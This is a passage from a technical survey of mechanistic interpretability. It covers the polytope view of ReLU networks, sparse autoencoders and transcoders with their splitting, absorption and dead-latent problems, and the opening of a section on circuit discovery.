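*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network as highly interpretable inside a polytope, because each output there is a single linear function of the inputs. But in a large model that function has thousands of terms, and people may find it no easier to read than a row of a weight matrix.

A polytope's spline code lists each neuron as 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. A code that covers several layers identifies a region in the input space of the first of those layers and the path that activations take through the rest. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ.

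### Six sectors

In the three-feature network every bias is zero, so the boundaries are three lines through the origin, each at right angles to one of the feature directions. They cut the stream into six 60-degree sectors:

| Spline code | Middle of the sector | Output for a stream vector x |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | f₁ | (f₁ · x, 0, 0) |
| 110 | f₁ + f₂ | (f₁ · x, f₂ · x, 0) |
| 010 | f₂ | (0, f₂ · x, 0) |
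| 011 | f₂ + f₃ | (0, f₂ · x, f₃ · x) |
| 001 | f₃ | (0, 0, f₃ · x) |
| 101 | f₁ + f₃ | (f₁ · x, 0, f₃ · x) |

The codes of neighbouring sectors have a Hamming distance of 1, and those of opposite sectors have a distance of 3. No sector has the code 000 or 111, because the three directions sum to zero. The three dot products therefore also sum to zero, so they can't all have the same sign.

Each feature on its own falls in the middle of its sector, and two equally strong features together fall in the middle of the sector between theirs. If feature 2 is less than half as strong as feature 1, the vector stays in sector 100, where neuron 2 is off.

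Two polytopes that share a boundary differ only in whether one neuron is on, so their maps are usually similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues infer that Hamming distance is a rough guide to how differently the network treats two inputs. They suggest that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps. In the small network, feature 1 would be the group 101, 100 and 110, which make up the half of the plane where neuron 1 is on, so the group here corresponds to a single neuron.

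### Why scale matters

Multiplying a stream vector by a positive number keeps it in the same sector, so the six sectors are ranges of directions. Sharkey likewise wrote in an online discussion of the paper that polytopes are essentially directions when every boundary passes through the origin, and that in general a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes.

Biases make scale matter as well. If every neuron has a bias of −0.2, the three lines move away from the origin and enclose a triangle around it with the code 000, which makes seven regions. Suppose the stream holds feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.8. Neuron 1's dot product is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and neuron 2's is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Scaling this vector gives:

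| Scale | Dot products of neurons 1 and 2 | Output | Spline code |
|---|---|---|---|
| × ¼ | 0.15, 0.075 | (0, 0, 0) | 000 |
| × ½ | 0.3, 0.15 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 100 |
| × 1 | 0.6, 0.3 | (0.4, 0.1, 0) | 110 |
| × 2 | 1.2, 0.6 | (1.0, 0.4, 0) | 110 |

The stream vector points the same way in every row, but at half scale the output no longer contains any sign of feature 2. The last two rows share a polytope, but the ratio of neuron 1's output to neuron 2's still falls from 4 to 2.5 between them because the affine map includes a constant.

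Black and colleagues use the same effect as their main argument against pure directions. They scaled up the hidden activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in an image classifier, and the classifier's answer changed to "cheetah". In a fully linear network, scaling would multiply every class score by the same number and leave the top class unchanged. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within a range of strengths, which the directions view doesn't specify. But much of the meaning survived the scaling, since a cheetah is also a big cat, so Black and colleagues want to amend the directions view rather than replace it.

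The argument is weaker for transformers. Before a block reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size, so doubling the whole vector doesn't change which neurons turn on in the next MLP. A commenter in the online discussion reasoned that this should favour meaningful directions, because the rescaling factor depends on everything in the stream and could easily push a feature into the wrong polytope. Sharkey found this reasonable but answered that each layer is still nonlinear, and an explanation probably has to account for that somewhere. Normalisation also preserves the relative strengths of features. If a new feature enters the stream, rescaling shrinks all the others and may take some below a neuron's threshold.

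### Too many regions to list

A layer of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ spline codes, and real networks use many of them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that, over 220,738 samples, the first MLP of a small two-layer transformer produced 67,313 distinct codes and the second produced 145,834. Each code in the second MLP covered an average of 1.5 samples, so an explanation with one part per polytope would be almost as long as a list of the inputs.

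Gaines and Bi prove that in a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. In the small network with biases, which has two inputs, the seven regions have an average of 2.6 neighbours, below the limit of 4. In Gaines and Bi's experiments with trained networks, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than empty ones. The bound makes it more practical to study a region together with its neighbours, as Black and colleagues propose, but it doesn't show whether neighbours share a meaning.

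A more basic objection in the same discussion was that any ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes, even one with random weights that has learned nothing. So the fact that polytopes exist and describe the network exactly isn't evidence that they help anyone understand it. Such evidence would have to indicate that training places the boundaries where meanings change. Black and colleagues tested three predictions of this kind on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on GPT-2 small.

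### Clusters with a common theme

If polytopes explain polysemanticity, a direction with several meanings should pass through several regions with one meaning each. To look for such regions, Black and colleagues clustered activations with HDBSCAN, which groups points that lie close together. They judged most of the clusters to be monosemantic. Some clusters in InceptionV1 corresponded to particular kinds of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT-2 small corresponded to DNA sequences or specific emotional states.

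They then clustered spline codes by Hamming distance, ignoring how strongly each neuron was active. These clusters also had recognisable themes, such as decimal points, spans of time, and references to figures and tables. On/off patterns can carry this much information because each digit shows which side of a boundary the activation lies on, and thousands of such constraints together confine it to a small region.

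This evidence is weaker than it looks. HDBSCAN leaves isolated points out of its clusters, so the result covers only inputs with close neighbours. A commenter also pointed out that the result supports two claims to different degrees. The first is that inputs with similar meanings produce similar activation vectors, which people who treat directions as the network's units would also expect. The second is that readings along one polysemantic direction fall into separate clusters, each with a clear meaning, which would be strong evidence for polytopes. Black and colleagues tested only the first claim, because they clustered whole vectors (in GPT-2 small, all 3,072 hidden neurons of an MLP at once).

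A related experiment gave evidence in favour of directions. Black and colleagues used NMF to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 small and compared each one with activations that they had already clustered by spline code. The directions were largely monosemantic, as they were in InceptionV1, although a strong version of the polytope view implies that even these directions should cross many boundaries and change meaning along the way. The plots include only the activations most closely aligned with each direction and omit the smallest clusters, which may make the directions look more monosemantic than they are. Black and colleagues still conclude that some directions keep a coherent meaning across all the polytopes of a layer.

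### Boundaries between classes

The second prediction was that networks place more boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. Activations from different classes also tend to lie further apart, and a longer line crosses more boundaries anyway. Black and colleagues therefore measured

boundary density = Hamming distance between two spline codes / Euclidean distance between the two activation vectors.

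In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. A Welch t-test, which compares two averages, gave t = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small, and a large sample can produce a p-value this low even for a small difference. The difference was larger in layers closer to the output, where the activations have more to do with the class and less with lines and textures. An untrained network showed no difference, so the objection about random weights does not apply to this result.

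*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) counted the regions in flat slices of a network's input space. Two slices around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. The paper attributes the gap to regions migrating towards the decision boundary late in training. The number of regions near data points falls at the same time, and *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) connects this fall with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its theory bounds the density of regions in terms of the penalty, and networks trained with more weight decay typically had fewer regions near the data.

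These results concern only the classes that a network was trained to separate. Most features in a language model have no comparable labels, so it is unclear whether polytope boundaries are also denser between those features.

### Where a direction stops being valid

Polytopes were also meant to specify the range of strengths over which a direction applies, which the direction alone does not give. The third prediction was that, as an activation is scaled up or down, the predicted class should tend to change where polytope boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues scaled hidden activations in InceptionV1 and recorded how boundary density and class scores changed.

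The density of boundaries peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin in every direction Black and colleagues examined, as if a shell of boundaries surrounded the origin. When they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times, as when the cougar turned into a cheetah. So the boundaries showed at most how far an activation can be scaled down before its meaning changes, not how far it can be scaled up. They suggest that the class may change because even a slight change in the map applied to a large vector can move the result a long way.

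Even the inner limit may have little to do with meaning, because in trained networks the shell also appeared along directions made of random noise. It did not appear in untrained networks.

### Regions don't combine

Directions are useful partly because people can add them together. In one commenter's example, adding a "taken on a sunny day" direction to the activation for a photograph of a duck should give a duck on a sunny day, but it isn't obvious how to do the same with regions. Each activation belongs to just one cluster, so clustering works like a dictionary in which only one entry can be active at a time. Twenty features that are each present or absent have more than a million combinations, and each combination could need its own cluster.

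Sharkey accepted that a region with one meaning at a high level may contain a combination of simpler features that clustering can't separate. He suggested looking for directions in the space of spline codes, meaning groups of neurons that switch on and off together. He expected these groups to interact, in which case adding them together would not always work. Black and colleagues concede that polytopes do not yet allow a description in terms of features that people can understand independently, and they are unsure whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

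They also argue that a dictionary of sparse directions would not be enough on its own. When features 1 and 2 occur together in the small network, the output is (1/2, 1/2, 0), not the sum of their separate outputs. If a₁ and a₂ are their strengths, the map for sector 110 is

neuron 1 = a₁ − a₂/2, neuron 2 = a₂ − a₁/2,

which gives the right answer. Each combination of features can interfere in its own way, and without calculating the interference a researcher can't tell which neurons will be on. If inputs are sparse enough for interference to be negligible, the problem disappears and so does much of the need for polytopes.

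In the discussion, a defender of directions replied that explaining a network through directions never required the network to be linear. In this view, nonlinearities turn the meaningful directions of one layer into new meaningful directions in the next, and a circuit explains how. Polytopes would then describe the step between the two sets of directions but would not replace them.

### Smooth activations and attention

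Most language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so their regions have no sharp edges. Black and colleagues point to earlier work by Balestriero and Baraniuk that replaces each digit of the spline code with a probability. Where ReLU takes the larger of 0 and z = w · x + b, smooth functions take a weighted average of the two. Swish, for example, is

Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z) = p × z + (1 − p) × 0, with p = sigmoid(z),

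where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and p acts as the probability that the neuron is on. At z = 3, p is 0.95 and the output is 2.86, close to ReLU's 3. At z = 0.5, p is only 0.62 and the output is 0.31. These soft polytopes are therefore blurred mainly near their boundaries.

The polytope description fits gated MLPs, like those in Llama 3, less well. These MLPs multiply Swish(w · x) by a second weighted sum, u · x. Even when w · x is large and positive, where Swish is nearly linear, the neuron's output is roughly (w · x)(u · x). This is quadratic in x, so the map inside a region is not affine.

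Attention causes a similar problem. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a transformer with piecewise-linear MLPs divides its input into affine regions when that input is a single token. A lone token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention block is affine. Normalisation isn't affine, but the paper argues that it leaves each vector in the region that earlier steps assigned to it. With more tokens, the attention weights depend on the input and multiply other activations that also depend on it. Black and colleagues left open how to describe polytopes in that case.

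### Linear maps of whole language models

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) makes a language model linear for a given prompt by holding the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function at the values they take on that prompt. The resulting linear map has one matrix for each input token. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, these matrices reproduce the output vector with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard numerical precision.

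A polytope's map holds for every input in the region, while Golden's holds only for the exact prompt and fails even for inputs close to it. Accuracy at one point is easy to achieve, because for any input x and output y the matrix yxᵀ/(x · x) turns x into y exactly. The contents of the matrices are more interesting evidence. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading singular vectors corresponded to plausible next words, such as "most", and to words from the prompt, such as "bridge", although some of the words had no clear connection with the prompt.

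*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) summarises each region's map by its centroid, the sum of the rows of the map's matrix, and proposes that features are directions in the space of these centroids. In the small network, the centroid is f₁ in sector 100 and f₁ + f₂ in sector 110. In each case it points to the middle of the sector.

The method uses centroids instead of activations because a direction in the activations can separate two groups of inputs even if later layers ignore the difference. A centroid is computed from the map itself, so it should reflect what the network does with an input. The computation requires only derivatives, so it also works for smooth networks. Walker and colleagues report that centroids gave sparser and more useful dictionaries than activations in vision transformers and suppressed spurious directions in a controlled test.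 But adding up the rows gives every output coordinate equal weight, so rotating the output axes changes the centroids. This is a drawback for a block that writes to the residual stream, where the axes are largely arbitrary.

### On/off patterns in GPT-2

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) asks whether the on/off patterns of a language model's neurons have a readable meaning, counting a neuron as on if its output exceeds 0.1. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, Balogh found seven neurons that are on for most tokens and an eighth that is on for 94.7% of tokens when all seven are off, but for 0.5% when all seven are on. Removing the layer's whole MLP raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 43.3% on tokens where all seven were off and by 10.1% on tokens where all seven were on. An untrained GPT-2 had no such pattern.

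Balogh reads this as a switch that selects the tokens that need nonlinear processing, while the sizes of the activations determine how much they get. The evidence for a switch is modest. The on/off states of eight selected neurons identified the quarter of tokens with the most nonlinear processing with 79.2% accuracy. The full activations did about as well, at 78.8%, but answering "no" every time would score 75%. Zeroing the eighth neuron alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so it indicates the pattern without causing it. The clean arrangement also did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large, and Balogh acknowledges that it may result from the small model's limited width.

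### Regions fitted to data

Shafran and colleagues ignore the neurons' boundaries and fit regions to the activations, using centres and local subspaces. The researcher chooses how many regions to fit, which keeps the number manageable. Some of their regions in Llama-3.1-8B covered a broad theme, such as films, and others covered a single token, such as "National". A concept like emotions was often spread over several neighbouring regions, much as Black and colleagues supposed that a feature is spread over neighbouring polytopes. But the fitted regions only describe where activations lie, and the network may not apply a single map within each.

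Sparse autoencoders also divide activation space into regions. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that these autoencoders are piecewise affine, because each applies a single affine map while the same latents are active. In theory, combining clustering with a separate PCA in each region could reconstruct activations more accurately, and the paper describes the autoencoder as giving up some of that accuracy for interpretability. All its regions share one dictionary, so a latent keeps the same direction in every region where it is active.

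## Sparse features learned by autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn a shared dictionary of directions from recorded activations. A modest number of these directions can combine into a great many activation vectors, so the dictionary avoids the main weakness of clustering.

### From superposition to a dictionary

If features are sparse and stored in superposition, each activation vector combines only a few of the network's unknown feature directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) infer that researchers might recover these directions, even though they outnumber the dimensions, by looking for a dictionary of directions in which every activation vector can be rebuilt from just a few entries.

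Neuroscientists and engineers worked on the same problem for images and signals in the 1990s. As Barez and colleagues explain, the classical algorithms search for the right strengths separately for each vector, which takes too long for a language model. A sparse autoencoder trains an encoder to estimate them in one step, and a decoder to rebuild the vector:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c.

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and each column dᵢ of D is that latent's direction. Training minimises

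‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and is weighted by λ. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every activation and double the length of every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

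The penalty also makes latent activations too small. If a latent of length 1 exactly matches a vector of length 1, training sets its activation z to minimise (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. TopK autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent, set any activation below it to zero and leave the rest unchanged. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma models and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama, in which hundreds of latents out of tens or hundreds of thousands are active at a time.

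A trained autoencoder provides a direction for each latent and the latent's activation on every token. The tokens on which a latent is active suggest what it responds to, and removing it from the residual stream shows what depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active mostly on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's".

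### When the penalty picks the right dictionary, and when it doesn't

In the three-feature network, the sparsity penalty favors the parts f₁, f₂ and f₃ over their opposites, whereas semi-NMF did not. The table gives the total activation needed to rebuild a stream vector exactly with each dictionary. The last row adds a new input in which features 1 and 2 occur together.

| Stream | f₁, f₂, f₃ | −f₁, −f₂, −f₃ | f₁, f₂, f₃, −f₃ |
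|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| f₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| f₃ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

As long as features occur alone, the penalty is 1 per input for the first dictionary and 2 for the second, so minimizing the penalty selects the true features.

Now suppose that features 1 and 2 usually occur together. Their sum is −f₃, which has length 1. The first dictionary needs two latents to reconstruct it, for a sparsity penalty of 2. Adding a fourth latent for the pair reduces the penalty to 1. An encoder can implement this solution with weights equal to twice each direction and biases of −1, which turn on exactly one latent for each of the four vectors.

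The network has no unit that corresponds to the fourth latent. When the pair occurs, neurons 1 and 2 each output 1/2, just as they would if the pair were rare. The autoencoder learns the fourth latent because the pair is common in its training text, and it would not learn that latent from the same network on text where the pair is rare.

The penalty can favor the wrong dictionary even with only three latents. If the pair makes up a share p of the inputs, the average penalty is 1 + p for the true dictionary and 2 − p for its opposite, so the opposite has the lower penalty when the pair accounts for more than half the inputs. Replacing the penalty with TopK doesn't settle which dictionary is right either. Both three-latent dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly with k = 2, but only the one with the pair latent does so with k = 1.

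*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstructing unlabelled activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Here each feature sometimes occurs alone, so the activations contain enough information to separate them, but the penalty still favours the pair.

Autoencoders don't always learn such composites. In a toy experiment in *Feature Hedging* (2025), an autoencoder with one latent for each feature recovered correlated features correctly. An autoencoder with too few latents had the opposite problem from the one in the table. It mixed part of one feature into the latent for another, and a stronger penalty did not help. A researcher who doesn't know how many features there are therefore risks mixtures with a small dictionary and composites with a large one.

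### Transcoders

An autoencoder trained on an MLP's output describes the result of the computation but not the computation itself. A transcoder reads the MLP's input h and predicts its output y:

z = ReLU(Eh + b), ŷ = Dz + c,

with the loss ‖y − ŷ‖² plus the same kind of penalty. This is the formula for an ordinary MLP, except that the hidden layer is much wider and only a few of its units are active at once. Each latent detects one direction in the input and writes another to the output, so it stands for a step of computation, as a hidden neuron does.

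Transcoders can create composites too. In the small network, a transcoder could copy the three neurons. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the penalty for this copy is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The penalty for a single latent that writes (1/2, 1/2, 0) is the length of that vector, 0.71. The composite latent therefore still has the lower penalty, though by a smaller margin than in the stream.

Transcoders also imitate MLPs inexactly. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, trace part of the error to sparsity, because with k latents active, the output must lie in the k-dimensional space spanned by their directions. A skip transcoder eases this limit by adding a linear map from input to output. Oldfield and colleagues instead use whole linear maps as units, with a few active on each token. Their layers imitated the MLPs of four models, with up to 3 billion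 parameters, more accurately than transcoders did at the same sparsity, and performed about as well on 34 probing and steering tasks. But a linear map that transforms thousands of numbers takes much more to describe than a transcoder latent, which has one input direction and one output direction.

A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea to the whole model. A latent reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

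ŷₘ = D₁→ₘz₁ + D₂→ₘz₂ + … + Dₘ→ₘzₘ.

When each layer has its own transcoder, information that several layers use may need a new latent in each. A cross-layer transcoder can represent that information with one latent for all of those layers, which shortens the chains that researchers have to trace in circuits.

The extra decoders are expensive. For a model with L layers, stream dimension d and e × d latents per layer, the number of weights is

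ed²(L² + 3L)/2,

compared with 2ed²L for separate transcoders. The ratio is (L + 3)/4, or about 11 for a model with 42 layers. Barez and colleagues put the training cost for Gemma-2-9B at roughly 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which is 160 days on a single one.

Transcoders still imitate a model's MLPs only roughly. When Ameisen and co-workers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the transcoder's output, the model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. They can match the original exactly on a given prompt, but only by keeping its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and adding the transcoder's error back at each layer.

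### Millions of latents

In 2023, researchers showed that sparse autoencoders worked on small models, but it was unclear whether they would work on large ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The training loss fell roughly as a power law with the amount of computation used. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token.

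One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to neuroscience, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Some responded both to instances of a concept and to discussion of it, such as code with a security flaw and prose about security flaws. There were also latents for deception, flattery and seeking power. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading too much into these, because a model that represents lying does not necessarily lie.

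The examples show that autoencoders can find abstract and recognisable latents in a large model, but the clearest examples were chosen for their clarity. The collection of latents was also incomplete, and the dictionary size needed to include a concept seemed to depend on how often the concept occurs.

OpenAI has since trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind has released JumpReLU autoencoders for its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. Barez and colleagues consider the two Gemma collections the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters.

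### Splitting

Feature splitting is the break-up of broad units in larger dictionaries. VPD's random masks discourage it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. One latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with an uppercase "L".

They detect such cases with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. They train it to recognise the feature first from one latent, then from the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count the feature as split. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases the probe finds.) Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

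Splitting can help, as a latent for "bank" might divide into one for investment banks and one for river banks. It is also harmless if a researcher can put the pieces back together. But if a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a unit for punctuation, even if the network uses that category. Splitting also makes enlarging the dictionary a poor way to find new features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Leask and co-workers, who found that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts.

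### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some of the tokens it should detect. A latent in Gemma-2-2B's third layer appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", and a latent for the word "short" activates instead.

To find out whether the second latent had taken over the spelling information, Chanin and colleagues compared both latents with a probe for "starts with S". The "short" latent pointed slightly along the probe's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the stream. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed only the part along the probe's direction, the rest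 of the latent had no significant effect on the task.

The sparsity penalty explains the gap. Suppose a general feature and a specific one have perpendicular directions p and c of length 1, and the specific one never occurs without the general one. Separate latents add 2 to the penalty whenever both features are present. A single latent along p + c, which has length 1.41, can represent both and adds only 1.41, provided the general latent stays off. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation. Absorption also appeared when they trained an autoencoder on four invented features, one of which occurred only with another. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly.

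They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates how common it is, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly takes its place. Absorption makes it risky to rely on a latent to detect something. A latent for deceptive text could look reliable on its strongest examples and still stay off for a kind of deception that has its own latent.

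### Matryoshka autoencoders and later repairs

Bussmann and colleagues change the loss to keep general latents useful. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, reconstructs each vector from only the first m latents, for several values of m, and adds up the errors. The early latents have to reconstruct the vector without the later ones, so they tend to learn general features and to stay active when a more specific latent is also active.

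With m = 3 and m = 4 in the small network, the first three latents would have to rebuild the pair f₁ + f₂ by themselves. Both reconstructions use the same activations, so a fourth latent for the pair would have almost nothing left to add. (The first three could still settle on the opposite directions if the pair were common enough.)

In a model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues followed a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. On synthetic data with a similar hierarchy, the Matryoshka version kept the general latents active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on a standard benchmark for Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka version substantially reduced splitting, absorption and composites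 but did not eliminate the underlying problems. The Matryoshka version's reconstructions are also slightly worse.

Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations and hierarchies. The latents of the best autoencoder, a Matryoshka one, detected their closest true features with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes, which were trained on the correct labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Every true feature in this test is a direction, so the autoencoders' errors can't come from wrongly assuming that features are linear. But the dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, which forces some mixing of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect dictionaries for language models always to be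 too small.

*SynthSAEBench* does not show that one autoencoder design is clearly best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark with different training settings and measured how closely any latent matched each true direction. With 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.825 and Matryoshka 0.375, the lowest of four designs. The highest- and lowest-scoring designs were the same with 20 active latents. Matryoshka's lead in one set of tests is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a design.

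Several newer designs attack the same faults in other ways:

- *Tree SAE* (2026) learns an explicit hierarchy of latents. It did about as well as Matryoshka on splitting and absorption and slightly worse on composites.
- *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second autoencoder on the first one's directions and penalises directions that it can rebuild from a few parts. Earlier work of this kind had broken down a latent for Einstein into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".
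- *C²R* (2026) penalises redundant activations across many inputs, on the grounds that absorption concerns when latents turn on and not only where they point.

### Dead latents and unexplained error

Many latents in large dictionaries never turn on. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed off for 10 million tokens:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Latents left |
|---|---|---|
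| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Between the second and third rows, the dictionary grows eightfold, but the number of working latents grows only 4.3-fold. Some of the "dead" latents may represent very rare things, since 10 million tokens is a small sample of text. Others receive no useful training signal, because they start in directions with few activations or because a strong penalty shuts them off early. Researchers can restart dead latents on examples that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, raise the penalty gradually, or add a loss term that encourages every latent to turn on.

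The latents that do work still leave part of the activation unexplained, up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet. Part of this loss comes from shrinkage, which TopK and JumpReLU reduce. The rest is the error term that Arora and colleagues object to, and it may include features missing from the dictionary.

But a smaller error doesn't guarantee better units. Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, these autoencoders had the lowest reconstruction error of any design but were poor at finding the true features. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions improved the reconstructions but worsened the match with the true features. The more flexible encoder was apparently fitting the interference between features.

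### Features that are not single directions

All these repairs assume that each feature is a direction. Engels and co-workers argue that some features of language models need at least two dimensions. In their best-known example, some models represent the days of the week in order around a circle.

An autoencoder could represent such a circle with seven latents, one for each day. They would reconstruct it perfectly, but a list of them would leave out the order of the days. A researcher could still recover the order by noticing that the directions of neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart.

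A continuous circle, such as one for the time of day, causes more trouble. Suppose n latents point at evenly spaced positions around the circle and only one is active at a time. Halfway between two neighboring latents, the unexplained share of the squared length is sin²(180°/n), which is 14.6% for 8 latents, 3.8% for 16 and 1.0% for 32. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a growing dictionary can keep adding latents for a single feature. Someone counting latents would then conclude that the network had dozens of separate features for time.

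One fix is to use a subspace as the unit instead of a direction, as Shafran and colleagues do with the local dimensions inside their regions. Subspaces are harder to test, which is partly why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave curved features out of their benchmark.

### Does the dictionary have to be the true one?

Mathematicians have proved that sparse dictionaries can be recovered when their directions are close enough to perpendicular. The three directions in the small network are far from perpendicular, and Barez and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable in large language models too. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds also often learn different latents. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat a dictionary as one of several valid approximations rather than as the network's true list of features.

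On this view, a dictionary can be useful without being true, just as a map can be useful while leaving out most of the landscape. An autoencoder can help researchers find concepts they weren't looking for, which a probe can't do because it needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. Researchers then have to test by experiment whether the corresponding latent is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it seems to explain and, as Barez and colleagues suggest, whether it affects anything else.

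This defence works better for exploration than for monitoring. The "starts with S" latent would lead a researcher to the right concept even though it doesn't activate on "short". To catch every word that starts with S, the researcher would do better to train a probe on labelled words, since none of the public Gemma dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested had latents that matched the probe's accuracy.

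## Circuits: explanations built from other units

A list of the features active on a prompt doesn't show which ones the network used. Suppose a language model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a latent for Texas is active. The model may have identified the state and then its capital, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, with the Texas latent active only because texts about Dallas often mention Texas. The same latents could be active in both cases, but replacing the Texas latent with one for California should change the answer only in the first case.

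To tell the two apart, researchers have to trace how features affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare features to cells and argue that researchers need something like a wiring diagram as well as the features themselves.

A circuit is a partial wiring diagram for one behaviour. Arora and colleagues define it as a sparse subgraph (V, E) of the network's computation, where the nodes V are units and the edges E are weighted arrows for causal influence. A unit counts as a separate node at each token, because a neuron may play one role at "Dallas" and another at "is".

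Neurons, directions, polytopes and latents are competing ways to divide a network. A circuit is built from units of one of these kinds rather than being an alternative to them, so it has their faults too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, because feature splitting had divided "say 'during'" among many narrower latents. Circuits for two of these prompts could therefore have different nodes even if the model does the same thing on both.

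### Finding a circuit step by step

Most methods follow roughly the same procedure, which Arora and colleagues apply to subject–verb agreement:

1. Write pairs of inputs that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They use 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to test it.
2. Choose a score for the behaviour. Here it is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
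3. Estimate how much each node contributes to the score.
4. Keep the k nodes with the highest estimates.
5. Ablate everything else on the test pairs, and calculate faithfulness and completeness.

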